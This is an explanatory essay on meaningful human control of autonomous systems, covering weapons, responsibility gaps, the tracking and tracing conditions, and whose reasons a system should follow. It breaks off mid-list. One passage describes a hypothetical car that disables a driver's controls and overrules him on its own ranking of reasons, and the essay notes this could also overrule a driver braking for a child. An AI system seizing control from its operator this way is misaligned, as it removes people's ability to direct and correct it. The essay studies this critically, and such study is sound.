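# Meaningful Human Control: How Much Control Is Required, and Who Should Hold It

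## What the demand for human control says, and three ways to read it

The demand for meaningful human control is that people, and not machines alone, control the morally serious outcomes of autonomous systems, which are machines and programs that run without a person directing each step. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, but people now use it in many other contexts, as Veluwenkamp notes in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (2022).

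The demand is for more than a human presence. Suppose a soldier sits at a console with a light and a fire button. She presses the button every time the light comes on, and she has no other information about the target. A human takes part in every attack, but it would be strange to say that she controls any of them, since an engineer could wire the light straight to the weapon and nothing would change. The example comes from *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a briefing for diplomats by Article 36, a British non-profit that works on the control of weapons. Article 36 (2015) later told members of parliament that control has to be more than a person pressing a button when a computer instructs them to.

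### Where the phrase comes from

Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, in an argument about British policy. That March, a defence minister, Lord Astor, had promised in Parliament that the operation of weapons systems would always be under human control. But the Ministry of Defence's 2011 doctrine note described a drone that reports possible targets to a supervisor, who then authorises the attack, and added that it would be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensors. According to the note, this would be entirely legal, provided the controlling system properly assessed the principles of the law of war.

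Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) was a reply to both statements. Even a fully autonomous weapon has some human who sets the parameters of its mission, so if that counts as control, the minister's promise excludes nothing. Article 36 asked instead for meaningful human control over individual attacks, with three requirements. The operator and the people who plan the attack must have adequate information about the target area, the reason for suggesting a particular target, the objectives, and the weapon's likely effects. A human operator must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. Article 36 did not settle whether any one of these people must meet all three requirements.

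In *Key elements of meaningful human control* (2016), Article 36 reduced the demand to two premises:

1. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control whatsoever.
2. A human who simply presses a "fire" button when a computer indicates, without clarity or awareness, does not have control in any substantive sense.

It follows that there must be substantial human control. "Meaningful" names that threshold, but the premises do not establish where it lies. The word is vague, as critics have said, but Article 36 left it open on purpose, as a starting point for the negotiations then under way between states at the United Nations. "Appropriate" or "sufficient" would have left the same question open. Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) describes the term as a placeholder and gives one small argument for it, which is that "meaningful" brings in concerns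 about dignity, while "sufficient" suggests a bare minimum.

Human control over a weapon comes in degrees, and a person can exercise most of it before the machine starts. Article 36's example in 2013 was the sensor-fused shell, a weapon already in use. A commander chooses a target area shortly before launch, and the shell's sensors then search that area and strike the first object that fits a stored profile, such as the heat of a vehicle's engine. A school bus could also fit that profile. The commander can't intervene after launch, so her control depends on what she knew and chose beforehand. If the area is small and the time short, she can know fairly well what else the shell might hit. Her control shrinks as either one grows.

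### In, on and out of the loop

People often describe the human's role in terms of a "loop". The standard definitions for weapons come from *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic. With a human in the loop, the weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, the weapon acts by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With a human out of the loop, it acts without any human input. The report also counts a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision is so limited that the human is effectively out of the loop.

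*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) summarises a taxonomy by Kevin Baum and Johann Laux that separates these by where the person stands in relation to the process that produces the output, rather than ranking them on a scale with "in" as the most control. A person in the loop is part of that process, and the output cannot appear without her. A person on the loop stands outside it and can stop or correct its output. Oversight, on this account, is work done on the loop. Someone who has to approve every output, like the soldier with the fire button, is in the loop, and if she approves as a matter of routine she supplies no oversight at all.

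The vocabulary has spread well beyond weapons and taken on other meanings. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces three lineages, in which the human in the loop prevents accidental harm in aviation, authorises consequential actions in weapons, and supplies feedback for further training in machine learning. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, think the metaphor does more harm than good. Being "in the loop" can mean only being kept informed, as among friends, while an engineer's control loop carries instructions back to the machine. A company that advertises a human in the loop can therefore imply that someone controls the system when that person is only kept informed, which Wilson and colleagues compare to greenwashing.

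A person with real power to refuse may still not use it because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. This bias can turn a careful reviewer into the soldier at the console, even if the equipment, her job title and the record of approvals stay the same. As *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* notes, the European Union's AI Act treats vigilance against automation bias as part of effective oversight. So a person's position in the loop doesn't determine how much control she has.

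### The responsibility gap

Much of the philosophical interest in human control comes from a worry about blame. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that people can fairly be held responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. This principle gives clear results for ordinary machines, because the manufacturer hands control to the operator by stating what the machine will do. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, unless the candle exploded, in which case its maker is responsible.

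Machines that learn upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that stores images of the ground it has crossed, records how hard each crossing was, and uses this data to steer. The vehicle drives into a hole, though the operator never commanded it to. The programmer chose a suitable algorithm and implemented it correctly. Because the vehicle steered by data it gathered after landing, nobody had enough control to deserve the blame. This is a responsibility gap, a situation in which a machine causes harm that seems to merit blame but no human can fairly be blamed.

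The obvious remedy is to have a person check the machine. Matthias considers this for a program that diagnoses lung cancer from biopsy images and calls it trivial, because the program is meant for places that have no senior pathologist, and nobody would need it if an expert were always there. He also thinks supervision fails where the machine is faster or better informed than its supervisor. This seems too quick as a general claim, since a hospital may have both the program and the pathologist and want the program to save her time. But the hospital then also has a reason to want her to approve results quickly, which brings back the problem of automation bias.

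Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the problem to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. The aircraft does not malfunction; it has full information and acts for its own reasons. Sparrow asks whom a court should try. The programmers could neither predict nor control the choices of a system that learns from experience. The officer who sent it out accepted a risk, as an artillery officer does, but the more the weapon chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to punish her for its choice. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone who can answer for each death, so he concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

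He grants that a rule requiring human approval for every use of lethal force would avoid the dilemma for a while, but he doubts the rule would last, because combat is getting faster than human reactions, an enemy can jam the radio link to the operator, and a state that drops the rule gains an advantage over those that keep it. He also points out that a pilot who chooses targets from icons drawn by an AI depends on the AI's judgement, even though the pilot fires the weapon.

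This argument is weakest in its treatment of the officer. She chooses the weapon, the place and the time, and in the case of the sensor-fused shell Article 36 was willing to treat such choices as a form of control. If they amount to enough control, there is no responsibility gap. Schulzke makes a related reply to Sparrow in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, arguing that the military chain of command already provides a way to assign responsibility. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) objects instead that the problem is wider than Matthias and Sparrow supposed. Large bureaucracies cause harms for which every member has a decent excuse, even without a learning machine. Blame is also not the only thing that can be missing. People may become unable to explain their own decisions to each other, public bodies may become unable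 to explain theirs to citizens, and engineers or managers may stop noticing that they have a duty to prevent harm.

### How much control, and whose

Matthias and Sparrow both ask whether anyone had enough control. That question has two parts, how much control is enough and who holds it, and answering one does not settle the other. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes the same distinction for control in general, which it treats as always relative to who has it and at what level. On this view, one group can be in control of a situation over which another group has lost control.

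A little notation keeps the two apart. Let c(p, o) be the control that person p has over outcome o, and let t be the amount that the demand requires. (A single number is a simplification, because knowledge and the power to act do not obviously add up.) Setting t answers the question of how much. It leaves at least three ways to answer the question of whose:

- On the some-person reading, every outcome has some person with enough control over it, possibly a different person each time: ∀o ∃p c(p, o) ≥ t.
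- On the right-person reading, the person who ought to control each outcome has enough control over it. If r(o) is that person, then ∀o c(r(o), o) ≥ t.
- On the same-person reading, one person has enough control over every outcome: ∃p ∀o c(p, o) ≥ t.

This report introduces the three readings and their names to compare positions; the writers discussed here do not sort themselves this way. *Meaningful Human Control Over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni De Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) fits the some-person reading, because its two conditions, tracking and tracing, require only one suitable human behind an outcome. Veluwenkamp is closer to the right-person reading. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, write of action by "a person (or persons)" and expect different people to act at different points, from maintenance to gathering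 information. Their position may be weaker than all three readings, since several people could share control over an outcome without any one of them reaching t.

The some-person and same-person readings contain the same quantifiers in a different order, which changes the meaning. Everyone has a mother, for example, but nobody is everyone's mother. The two readings are equivalent if there is only one outcome, so it matters whether the demand covers a single attack or a whole weapon system. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that Article 36 asked for control over individual attacks, but the phrase spread without that qualification and people now apply it to whole weapon systems. For a single attack, "a human is in control" is fairly clear. For a system that operates for years, it could mean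 that someone is always in control or that the same person always is.

Take a waterworks where software sets the dose of chlorine day and night and three operators cover three shifts. The town's rules leave ordinary doses to the operator on duty and reserve unusually high ones for the plant's chemist. The town could run the plant in any of these ways:

| Arrangement | Some person | Right person | Same person |
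|---|---|---|---|
| Each operator understands and can change every dose on her own shift, high ones included | yes | no | no |
| Operators control ordinary doses; the software holds a high dose until the chemist decides | yes | yes | no |
| An engineer at the supplier controls every dose remotely, and the software waits for him | yes | no | yes |
| As in the first row, but the night operator approves whatever appears on the screen | no | no | no |

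The first arrangement fails the right-person reading even if the night operator handles a high dose very well, because the decision was the chemist's. The second and third arrangements show that the right-person and same-person readings are independent. The first arrangement needs three well-trained operators with good displays, the second needs a hold on high doses and a chemist who answers the phone at night, and the third needs a remote link that does not fail. Only the fourth creates a responsibility gap of the kind Matthias described, and even there one might blame the night operator for not looking.

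### Why anyone wants it

Who should hold control depends on what the control is for. Davidovic (2025), in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, argues that policies for AI in war need a careful taxonomy of the ways humans can exert control. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, find separate grounds for human control of weapons in the law of war, responsibility and human dignity, and derive distinct human obligations from them. Across all kinds of system, four reasons for human control come up most often, and they can support giving control to different people.

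If the reason for human control is safety, control belongs with whoever catches the most errors. At the waterworks that might be an experienced night operator, even though the rules give control to the chemist. It might be nobody if the software makes fewer mistakes alone than with a human involved.

Responsibility requires a person who can fairly answer for the outcome. A town or an army can name that person in advance, but unless she also has real control, she takes the blame, like Sparrow's officer, for choices she did not make.

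Dignity concerns the person being attacked. Sparrow argues that respect for an enemy requires someone to accept responsibility for the decision to take his life, and that his relatives are entitled to know who that was and the reasons for the decision. Someone who considered the particular target at the time could tell them, but an engineer who wrote the targeting software years earlier could hardly do so.

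Legitimacy matters most when a public body uses the system, because citizens need to be able to question the people who exercise public power. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that AI can move discretion from officials to technical experts and data analysts, often in private companies, whose work the public finds harder to examine. If such an analyst understands the system thoroughly and controls every decision it produces, the arrangement satisfies the some-person reading, and perhaps the same-person reading too, but the officials whom citizens can hold to account have lost control.

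## The proposal that one responsible person is enough

Santoni De Sio and van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, argue that a system under meaningful human control must respond to the relevant human reasons, and that at least one person behind it must understand it and know that she is responsible for what it does. She need not be the operator, and she can be far away when the system acts. They wrote because the principle of human control already had wide support, but nobody had a theory detailed enough to guide lawmakers or engineers.

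### Guidance control

Their theory comes from the debate about free will. Every human action has causes in genes, brains and circumstances, so some philosophers doubt that anyone is responsible for anything. Compatibilists reply that a person can be responsible for an action with such causes if she has the right kind of control over it. If responsibility depends on how a person's reasons connect with what happens, that connection could pass through a machine, and she could be responsible for a decision she delegated to it. She could not be if responsibility required a special human power to escape causes, because the machine lacks that power.

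The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza set out a compatibilist theory in a 1998 book, in which a person is responsible for an action only if she has guidance control over it. Guidance control requires that the mechanism that leads to the action, such as her ordinary deliberation, is her own and is moderately responsive to reasons.

A man with agoraphobia sees from his window that someone in the street needs help. Helping would not put him at serious risk, and he agrees that he ought to, but his phobia keeps him indoors. He recognises the reason but can't act on it, so his mechanism is not responsive enough. The test is what the mechanism would do if the reasons were different, whether or not he could have made them different. "Moderately" means that the mechanism may miss some reasons, but it must recognise strong ones and act on them in a broad enough range of circumstances.

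A mechanism is a person's own if she has taken responsibility for it. To do that, she must see that her decisions affect the world and that other people may react morally to her because of those effects, and her evidence must support both beliefs. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin knows that the method is random, so she has to answer for the result. A brainwashed person's mechanism may respond to reasons very well, but it belongs, in effect, to whoever installed it.

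### Tracking

Santoni De Sio and van den Hoven extend this theory from one mind to people and machines working together. They treat the machine as part of the mechanism through which people act, in line with philosophers who hold that the mind extends into the tools it uses. Their "system" therefore includes the operators and their screens as well as the device.

Responsiveness to reasons becomes the tracking condition, which requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the relevant facts. The definition of "respond" draws on Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose you are watching a Wimbledon final and leave to make coffee when Federer is about to beat Nadal. You come back, see him serving for the match, and switch off, believing that he is this year's champion. In fact rain had stopped play, and the BBC was showing last year's final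 between the same two men. Play later resumes and Federer wins. Your belief was true and you had good grounds for it, but you didn't know that he had won, because you would have believed the same if he had lost.

The same test applies to a machine. Let P be the claim that there are children near a target. A weapon's sensors track P if two things hold:

- if P were true, the system would register P;
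- if P were false, the system would not register P.

A good record doesn't establish that a system tracks what it is meant to track. One image classifier separated photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without error, but by detecting snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Tracking also depends on who reads the output. Santoni De Sio and van den Hoven point out that a fuel gauge that always shows 10% too much tracks the fuel for a crew that knows about the error, but not for a new crew that doesn't.

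The system must respond to people's reasons as well as to the facts. An officer might have a reason to hold fire because children are present, and lose that reason if they turn out to be young men carrying explosives. The system's behaviour would have to change accordingly. The machine doesn't need general moral understanding for this, because other parts of the system can make up for some of what it lacks. A car that can't interact safely with pedestrians and cyclists may still be under control if the town gives it a separate lane.

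No fixed amount of responsiveness counts as enough. People have to set a reasonable threshold for each purpose, and Santoni De Sio and van den Hoven expect it to vary. For example, they think a robot in a hospital should respond more to a user's distress than one in a shop.

Tracking doesn't make a system good, either. They imagine a commander who knows that her weapon can't comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. In their view, this attack meets the tracking condition, because the weapon responds to her reasons and to the features of the world she cares about. The conclusion makes sense, though it sounds perverse. She acted deliberately and is guilty, and a theory that put the weapon outside her control would give her an excuse. But "relevant" reasons must then include ones that are plainly wrong. Santoni De Sio and van den Hoven say that nobody can establish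 in advance whose reasons a system should track, and that people must decide this case by case.

### Tracing

A person can be responsible for something she couldn't control at the time. A drunk driver may be unable to respond to reasons when she crashes, but her responsibility traces back to her choice to drink, knowing that she would drive. If somebody drugged her tea instead, responsibility traces back to that person. Philosophers usually apply this idea to the earlier and later acts of one person, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply it across several people and the machines between them.

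They illustrate this with a pilot whose aircraft has a collision-avoidance system. In a split-second emergency he should normally defer to the system, though he can override it. He therefore has an earlier duty to check, or have others check, that the cockpit will let him do what he ought to do. If he neglects the check and then cannot avoid a collision, responsibility traces back to him. If he did check, but relied on engineers who had failed in their own duties, responsibility traces back to the engineers. Designers also have a duty to build the system so that its users can check this without undue difficulty.

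The tracing condition generalises the example. There must be at least one human involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system who

- understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have, and
- understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions toward her because of those effects and her role.

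The same person must both understand the weapon and be aware of her own responsibility for its use. Suppose that a weapon's programmers know its limits very well but assume that commanders will answer for its use. The commanders accept this, but poor training leads them to overestimate the weapon. Nobody intends any misuse, yet there is a responsibility gap, because the people who understand the weapon are not the ones who accept responsibility for using it.

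The person who meets both requirements can differ from one action of the system to the next, as on the some-person reading. How much control she needs is less clear. Someone can be "in a position to understand" a system that she has never studied. Elsewhere Santoni De Sio and van den Hoven describe tracing more strictly, as requiring people along the chain who are able and motivated to prevent bad outcomes. A junior engineer might understand a dangerous flaw in a product and know that she will get the blame, while the directors ignore her warnings. She would meet the tracing condition as defined. If the directors' reasons count as relevant, the product would also meet the tracking condition, even though the one person who understands it can't change it. Santoni De Sio and van den Hoven could reply that tracing also requires someone to endorse the system, as they say in one passage, and the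 engineer doesn't. That reply seems right, but the definition itself includes neither endorsement nor the power to change the system.

### Control from a distance

Peter Asaro and other critics of autonomous weapons hold that a human must decide to start each attack close to the time it happens. Roorda argues instead that NATO's targeting procedures already provide enough control. If commanders follow them, they will use a weapon only where it behaves as they intend. If they knowingly use it elsewhere, they are culpable for that decision. On this view, someone is responsible for the attack in both cases, even if nobody takes part in the moment of firing.

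Santoni De Sio and van den Hoven accept part of this proposal. They agree that a person can control an outcome from far away and long before it happens, because control depends on how the outcome relates to her reasons and her understanding. But following a procedure doesn't guarantee understanding. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, on what a general would have to consider before using such a weapon, including its accuracy compared with human-operated weapons, whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, whether her staff could switch it off immediately, and whether the enemy could take over its software. A commander who can't assess these things fails the tracing condition, even if the regulations name her as responsible.

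Being in the loop is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for control. It isn't necessary because a commander who meets the tracing condition can stay in control of a weapon that no longer needs her input, if the weapon still tracks the relevant reasons. It isn't sufficient, as the soldier with the fire button shows. Even a better-informed person may be able to influence only the less important parts of the process, or may be too slow or too badly trained to respond when she has to.

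Other writers disagree about how far this goes. *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2025) distinguishes systems that extend a person's will from systems onto which she offloads it, and argues that even off-the-loop systems can extend a person's will and so remain under meaningful human control. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025) is stricter about weapons. It would allow some with a human in or on the loop under restrictive conditions, but prohibit those with a human out of the loop. It also argues that collective responsibility may help with the responsibility gap, so one can think that people can share responsibility for a weapon and still want someone there who can stop it.

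The tracing condition shifts much of designers' work away from the device. When a car shares the driving, someone has to decide which tasks go to the computer and find out whether real drivers can and will do the rest. Driver training and licensing may also have to change. New liability rules alone wouldn't be enough, because holding a driver responsible doesn't necessarily make her better at supervising.

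### Nearer and more remote reasons

The tracking condition doesn't specify which reasons a system should follow when it can follow several. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, proposed a scale for sorting these reasons, with cars that drive themselves part of the time as their example.

They start from John Michon's traffic psychology model, which divides driving into planning the trip, manoeuvring, and operating the wheel and pedals. On that model, a driver might count as in control merely because the car is going where she planned, and software could count as a controller on the same terms as a human. They want a notion of control that requires more of the controller but also lets people outside the car count as controllers.

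For this they turn to the philosophy of action, where one piece of behaviour can have several true explanations, nested inside each other. A car steers right because the driver intends to leave the highway, which she wants to do because she wants to get home, perhaps so that she can sleep and do her job well the next day. Her intention to steer right is a near, or "proximal", reason, and her plan to get home is a more remote, or "distal", one. A distal reason is usually further from the behaviour in time, and it is more complex because it affects the car only through nearer reasons, such as the intention to make a particular turn. The norms and laws of the driver's society are more distal than her own plans. "Proximal" and "distal" describe a reason's place in this order, not its absolute distance from the behaviour. If someone on Earth wants to steer a Mars vehicle away from a crater and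 it responds 14 minutes later, it is still responding to a proximal reason.

The scale allows several people to share control of one car. The driver typically has the nearer reasons, and governments have more remote ones, which they express through traffic law. Designers also shape how the car behaves. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio hold that designers and policy-makers can exercise control without driving or supervising the car. Similarly, a train passenger carries out her plan to reach a town by noon without choosing the speed or the route.

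Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can increase human control, as long as it makes the car respond better to the relevant reasons. A car that switches between human and automatic driving follows near reasons well, because it slows when the driver brakes. But a driver who takes her hands off the wheel still intends to arrive safely. If the car doesn't detect a lorry ahead, and doesn't pull over when she ignores its warnings, it fails to follow that intention. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio interpret a fatal Tesla crash in 2016 in this way.

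They then give an example of a rule that an engineer might build in:

1. Respond to a nearer reason if and only if it doesn't conflict with a more remote one.
2. Among the reasons that pass this test, respond to the nearest.

In one of their stories, Lucy drives home manually through fog, and the car lets her. When a wreck appears in her lane, the car swerves around it, because her intention to keep straight conflicts with her plan to get home safely. In the other story, John is using the autopilot when he sees the same wreck. He doesn't want to stop, so he grabs the wheel and accelerates. The car disables the controls, pulls over and tells him to put on his safety vest and help, because the duty to rescue is more remote on the scale than his plan to go home.

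Mecacci and Santoni de Sio don't recommend this car. Another rule could favour the driver's freedom, and they say that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a car should track. The scale puts reasons in order, but deciding which end takes priority is a further moral choice.

The rule also depends on a judgement about when two reasons conflict. Suppose Lucy brakes hard because she has seen a child whom the sensors have missed. Braking serves her plan to get home without hurting anyone, but the car might treat it as conflicting with a rule against stopping on a fast road. If it does, the people who wrote the test for conflicts have overruled her. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio answer a related worry, that machines can't recognise reasons, by saying that the people and surroundings in the wider system can do some of the recognising. That is true of a separate lane or a well-placed barrier,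 but it doesn't help much when the driver has recognised the reason and the car has taken control from her.

### Tracking with nobody in the decision

John's car raises a more basic objection. The tracking condition concerns how a system behaves, so a system could meet it with no human taking part in any particular decision. On this criticism, "human" means only that the machine responds to the kinds of reasons people respond to, and once someone has verified this, the machine can decide every case by itself. That looks like a plan for building moral machines, which many philosophers think impossible or undesirable, and it is strange to call it human control.

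The objection would defeat tracking as a complete theory of control, but Santoni De Sio and van den Hoven never claimed it was one. They also require tracing, and a machine that responded perfectly to moral reasons would fail that condition if nobody behind it both understood it and knew they were responsible for it. They compare such a machine to a victim of manipulation, whose behaviour responds to somebody's reasons but not to her own.

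Part of the objection still holds, because the person who meets the tracing condition may have finished her work before the system handles its first case. There may then be no human who considers this particular patient or target. Santoni De Sio and van den Hoven accept this because they set out to defend control at a distance. Whether it is a defect depends on what the control is for. An earlier decision may be enough to blame someone fairly, but not to respect dignity as Sparrow understands it.

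Battaglia (2026), in *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems*, starts from the same account of guidance control and argues that only persons can satisfy its two conditions. In her view, autonomy involves giving reasons to other people and accepting theirs, and taking part in a community whose members hold each other to account, and machines do neither. This mostly supports the tracing condition, which requires a person to own what the system does. But it also means that "responsive to reasons" means less when applied to a machine than to a human. A thermostat's behaviour varies with the temperature, and a machine's behaviour can vary with people's reasons in much the same way, without the machine recognising them as reasons. If so, tracking is a weaker condition than the one Fischer and Ravizza imposed on persons, and the theory depends more on tracing.

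### When the reasons don't settle the matter

Even a system that identifies every relevant reason may not be able to work out what to do. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, calls this reasons underdetermination and thinks it is common. The philosopher Joseph Raz gives the example of a person choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Neither need be better. They aren't exactly equal either, because then a slightly higher salary in law would settle the question, and often it wouldn't. Kozlovski adds the case of an officer whose soldiers mutiny over unpaid wages. Commanders have met mutinies with negotiation and with executions, and the officer has to weigh justice against expedience and deterrence against reconciliation. There may be no single best response for more data to reveal.

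Kozlovski examines three ways of making the tracking condition more precise and finds that none solves this problem:

- Veluwenkamp has proposed that systems should track only good reasons, as opposed to whatever reasons happen to motivate people. But good reasons are exactly what leave the choice between law and the clarinet open.
- Designers could set explicit moral limits on the situations and reasons that a system handles, which is one of four design properties that later writers drew from tracking and tracing. Open choices would remain inside the limits.
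- The scale of nearer and more remote reasons might seem to help, but Kozlovski argues that it needs a common unit for measuring reasons, and there may be no such unit.

The criticism of the scale seems too strong. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that only relative position matters, and a rule that the more remote reason always wins needs no unit of weight. But the rule doesn't help when two reasons are equally remote, as when two patients need the same organ. And reasons may not settle whether to adopt the rule.

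Underdetermination also causes trouble for tracing. Suppose Herbert, a manager, rejects a job applicant because a program recommended it. The program is biased, but it is accredited and opaque, and he justifiably believes that it is fair. He can't explain the rejection, and having the program give its reasons may not be enough to fix this. Kozlovski shows why with a meal-planning program that recommends a banana over a pear because bananas are creamy. When the user points out that pears are sweet, the program's reply accepts this but gives no reason to prefer creaminess to sweetness. A doctor who gives an organ to one patient and not another has to justify the comparison, so if she relies on a program, she needs to know the trade-offs it makes.

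Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could reply that tracking requires a sufficient response to reasons, and that a person who chooses law over the clarinet has not failed to respond to them. Raz himself holds that either choice accords with reason. So a system could meet the tracking condition by picking any option the reasons permit, as long as it would have picked differently if the reasons had ruled that option out.

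Tracing would then have to cover the rest of the choice. Someone must know that the system breaks such ties and how it does so, and must accept that others will hold her responsible for the result, as a person who tosses a coin does. A designer who deliberately writes the tie-breaking rule can meet this standard. It is harder to meet when the system has learned its preferences from data, because people may not notice there was a tie.

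Kozlovski suggests three possible solutions and leaves it to further work to assess them. Designers could replace a vague standard, such as the "best" candidate, with one of its possible precise meanings. The system could make no recommendation in such cases, but it would then be much less useful if they are as common as Kozlovski thinks. Or a person could commit herself to one of the options, which, on the philosopher Ruth Chang's view, would give her a new reason to choose it.

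Someone has to make the commitment, however. In the organ case, it could be the doctor, the hospital or the company that wrote the software, and any of them might understand the system and accept responsibility for the result. The requirement of at least one responsible person is met whichever of them decides, but Veluwenkamp objects that the right one must decide.

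## The argument that the right person must be in control

Veluwenkamp defines meaningful human control as a relation between a system and a particular person. In a given context, a system is under someone's meaningful human control if she has the kind of control over it that makes her morally responsible. We can therefore always ask whose control a system is under, and it may be the wrong person's. Veluwenkamp (2022) reached this question through a narrower problem with Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's requirement that a system track the relevant human reasons, which is that other writers who took up the idea meant different things by "reason".

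### What people want and what they have reason to do

Alida brings an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and doesn't want to get wet. That belief and desire are her motivating reason, the reason for which she acts. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, whether or not anybody notices it. On the dominant view, motivating reasons are states of mind and normative reasons are facts. If the sky stays clear, Alida has a motivating reason to carry the umbrella but no normative reason. If rain is coming and she doesn't see why that matters, she has only a normative reason.

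Mecacci and Santoni de Sio put intentions, plans and values on their scale of nearer and more remote reasons. Veluwenkamp thinks a system should track normative reasons instead. He argues from Fischer and Ravizza's theory of responsibility, which the tracking condition is based on. They designed the theory to excuse people such as an addict with irresistible desires. She has motivating reasons to take the drug, since she wants a high and believes the drug will give her one. But she can't act on the facts that count against taking it, such as the better life she would have without it. If responding to motivating reasons were enough, she would be in control and fully to blame. The theory must therefore be about normative reasons, and so must a tracking condition based on it.

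The scale still works after this change, because people can be mistaken at every point on it. A driver may wrongly believe that the next exit is hers, or that an early night will help her career. Designers would have to change their aims, however. Steven Umbrello proposed that a smart heating system should vary with the moral reasoning of the people in the home. Veluwenkamp changes "reasoning" to "reasons", because people can reason badly.

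This correction has a drawback that he doesn't discuss. If the heating follows a resident's actual reasons rather than what she thinks they are, somebody has to decide what her reasons are, and in practice that will often be the designer. The system might then serve her better while she has less say over it.

### If everyone has the same reasons

People who worry about responsibility for machines often confuse whether the appropriate person is responsible for a harm with whether we know who that person is. An engineer may be entirely to blame for a fault that nobody can trace to her, because hundreds of people worked on the software or because the program is opaque. Veluwenkamp holds that an account of meaningful human control has to address both questions, since Sparrow's condition for a just war is that we can hold someone responsible for each death. Suppose an account counts a weapon as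 under control if and only if it always chooses the option with the fewest casualties. That is a worthy aim, but the account gives the family of someone killed unjustly no way to find out who is responsible.

His main argument has three premises:

1. Meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible if a system causes harm.
2. The tracking condition plays an important part in telling us this.
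3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, the tracking condition cannot play that part.

This account of control is therefore incompatible with any moral theory on which all reasons are agent-neutral. He cites the account's own supporters for the second premise. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio write that identifying whose reasons a system tracks helps determine who controls it and to what extent. In a study of lorries driving in convoy, the drivers count as responsible to the extent that the vehicles respond to their intentions.

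The third premise uses a distinction from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. A reason can be written in the form "there is a reason for p to do whatever has feature R". The reason is agent-relative if the description of R mentions p, and agent-neutral if it doesn't. If I should visit my mother because she is *my* mother, my reason is agent-relative. If I should visit her because the visit would produce a certain amount of happiness, my reason is agent-neutral, and I would have an equally strong reason to visit a stranger if that would produce as much happiness. Classical utilitarianism holds that all moral reasons are agent-neutral.

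Tracking can single out the operator only if the operator and the designer have different normative reasons for the car to behave in one way or another. If all reasons are agent-neutral, everyone has the same reasons, so a car that tracks the operator's reasons also tracks the designer's.

Tracking concerns what the car should do, and the operator and designer have the same reasons for wanting it to act one way rather than another. Even with the same aims, they may have different reasons for their own actions, since the operator can brake and the designer can only write better software, but that difference doesn't affect tracking.

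The problem seems to go further than Veluwenkamp takes it. Suppose the operator has a reason that *she* not kill a child, and the designer has a separate reason that *he* not kill one. These reasons are agent-relative, but both favour braking when a child is in the road, and both lapse when the road is clear. The car's behaviour varies with the two reasons in the same way, so we can't tell from its behaviour whose reason it is tracking. Tracking distinguishes between people only when their reasons favour different actions, as when the driver's child is ill at home and she alone has a reason to hurry. When a life is at stake on the road, everyone's reasons usually favour the same action.

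Veluwenkamp sees three possible responses. Supporters of the account could deny that reasons are agent-neutral, but this would conflict with many moral theories, including most forms of consequentialism. They could return to motivating reasons, which always belong to somebody because they are states of mind. But then they could no longer appeal to the theory of responsibility that made the account plausible. He prefers the third response, which is to stop using tracking to decide who is responsible. The system must still respond to the relevant normative reasons and facts, but tracing alone determines who is in control and who is responsible for the outcome.

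Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, try to keep a larger role for tracking. They imagine a program that handles correspondence for a professor who leads a research group. She is committed to mentoring because she supervises students, and she has a duty of confidentiality because she belongs to an institution. Even if that duty ultimately rests on reasons that everyone shares, it enters the program's instructions through her role. The program therefore tracks reasons that are hers, and she is responsible for what it does with them. Baum and colleagues accept that their account then covers only cases where someone occupies such a role.

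On their view, we first identify the person by her role and then use tracking to determine whether she has control. Someone who wants the right person in control can accept this order, but must then explain why that person should have the role.

### From missing blame to missing control

In a footnote that goes beyond the main argument of his 2022 article, Veluwenkamp writes that control matters even if responsibility gaps don't exist, because it should then "make sure that the correct human agent has the kind of control for responsibility". He therefore requires a particular person to be responsible, whereas any responsible person would be enough if the only danger were that nobody is responsible.

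Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, argue that responsibility gaps don't exist. They think the usual definition contradicts itself because it says that blame is fitting but there is no human to blame. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to attribute it, and if there is a reason to do something, it must be possible to do it. So if blame is fitting, it is possible to blame someone.

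They also explain why philosophers have thought they saw such gaps:

- A terrible outcome can be an accident for which nobody deserves blame.
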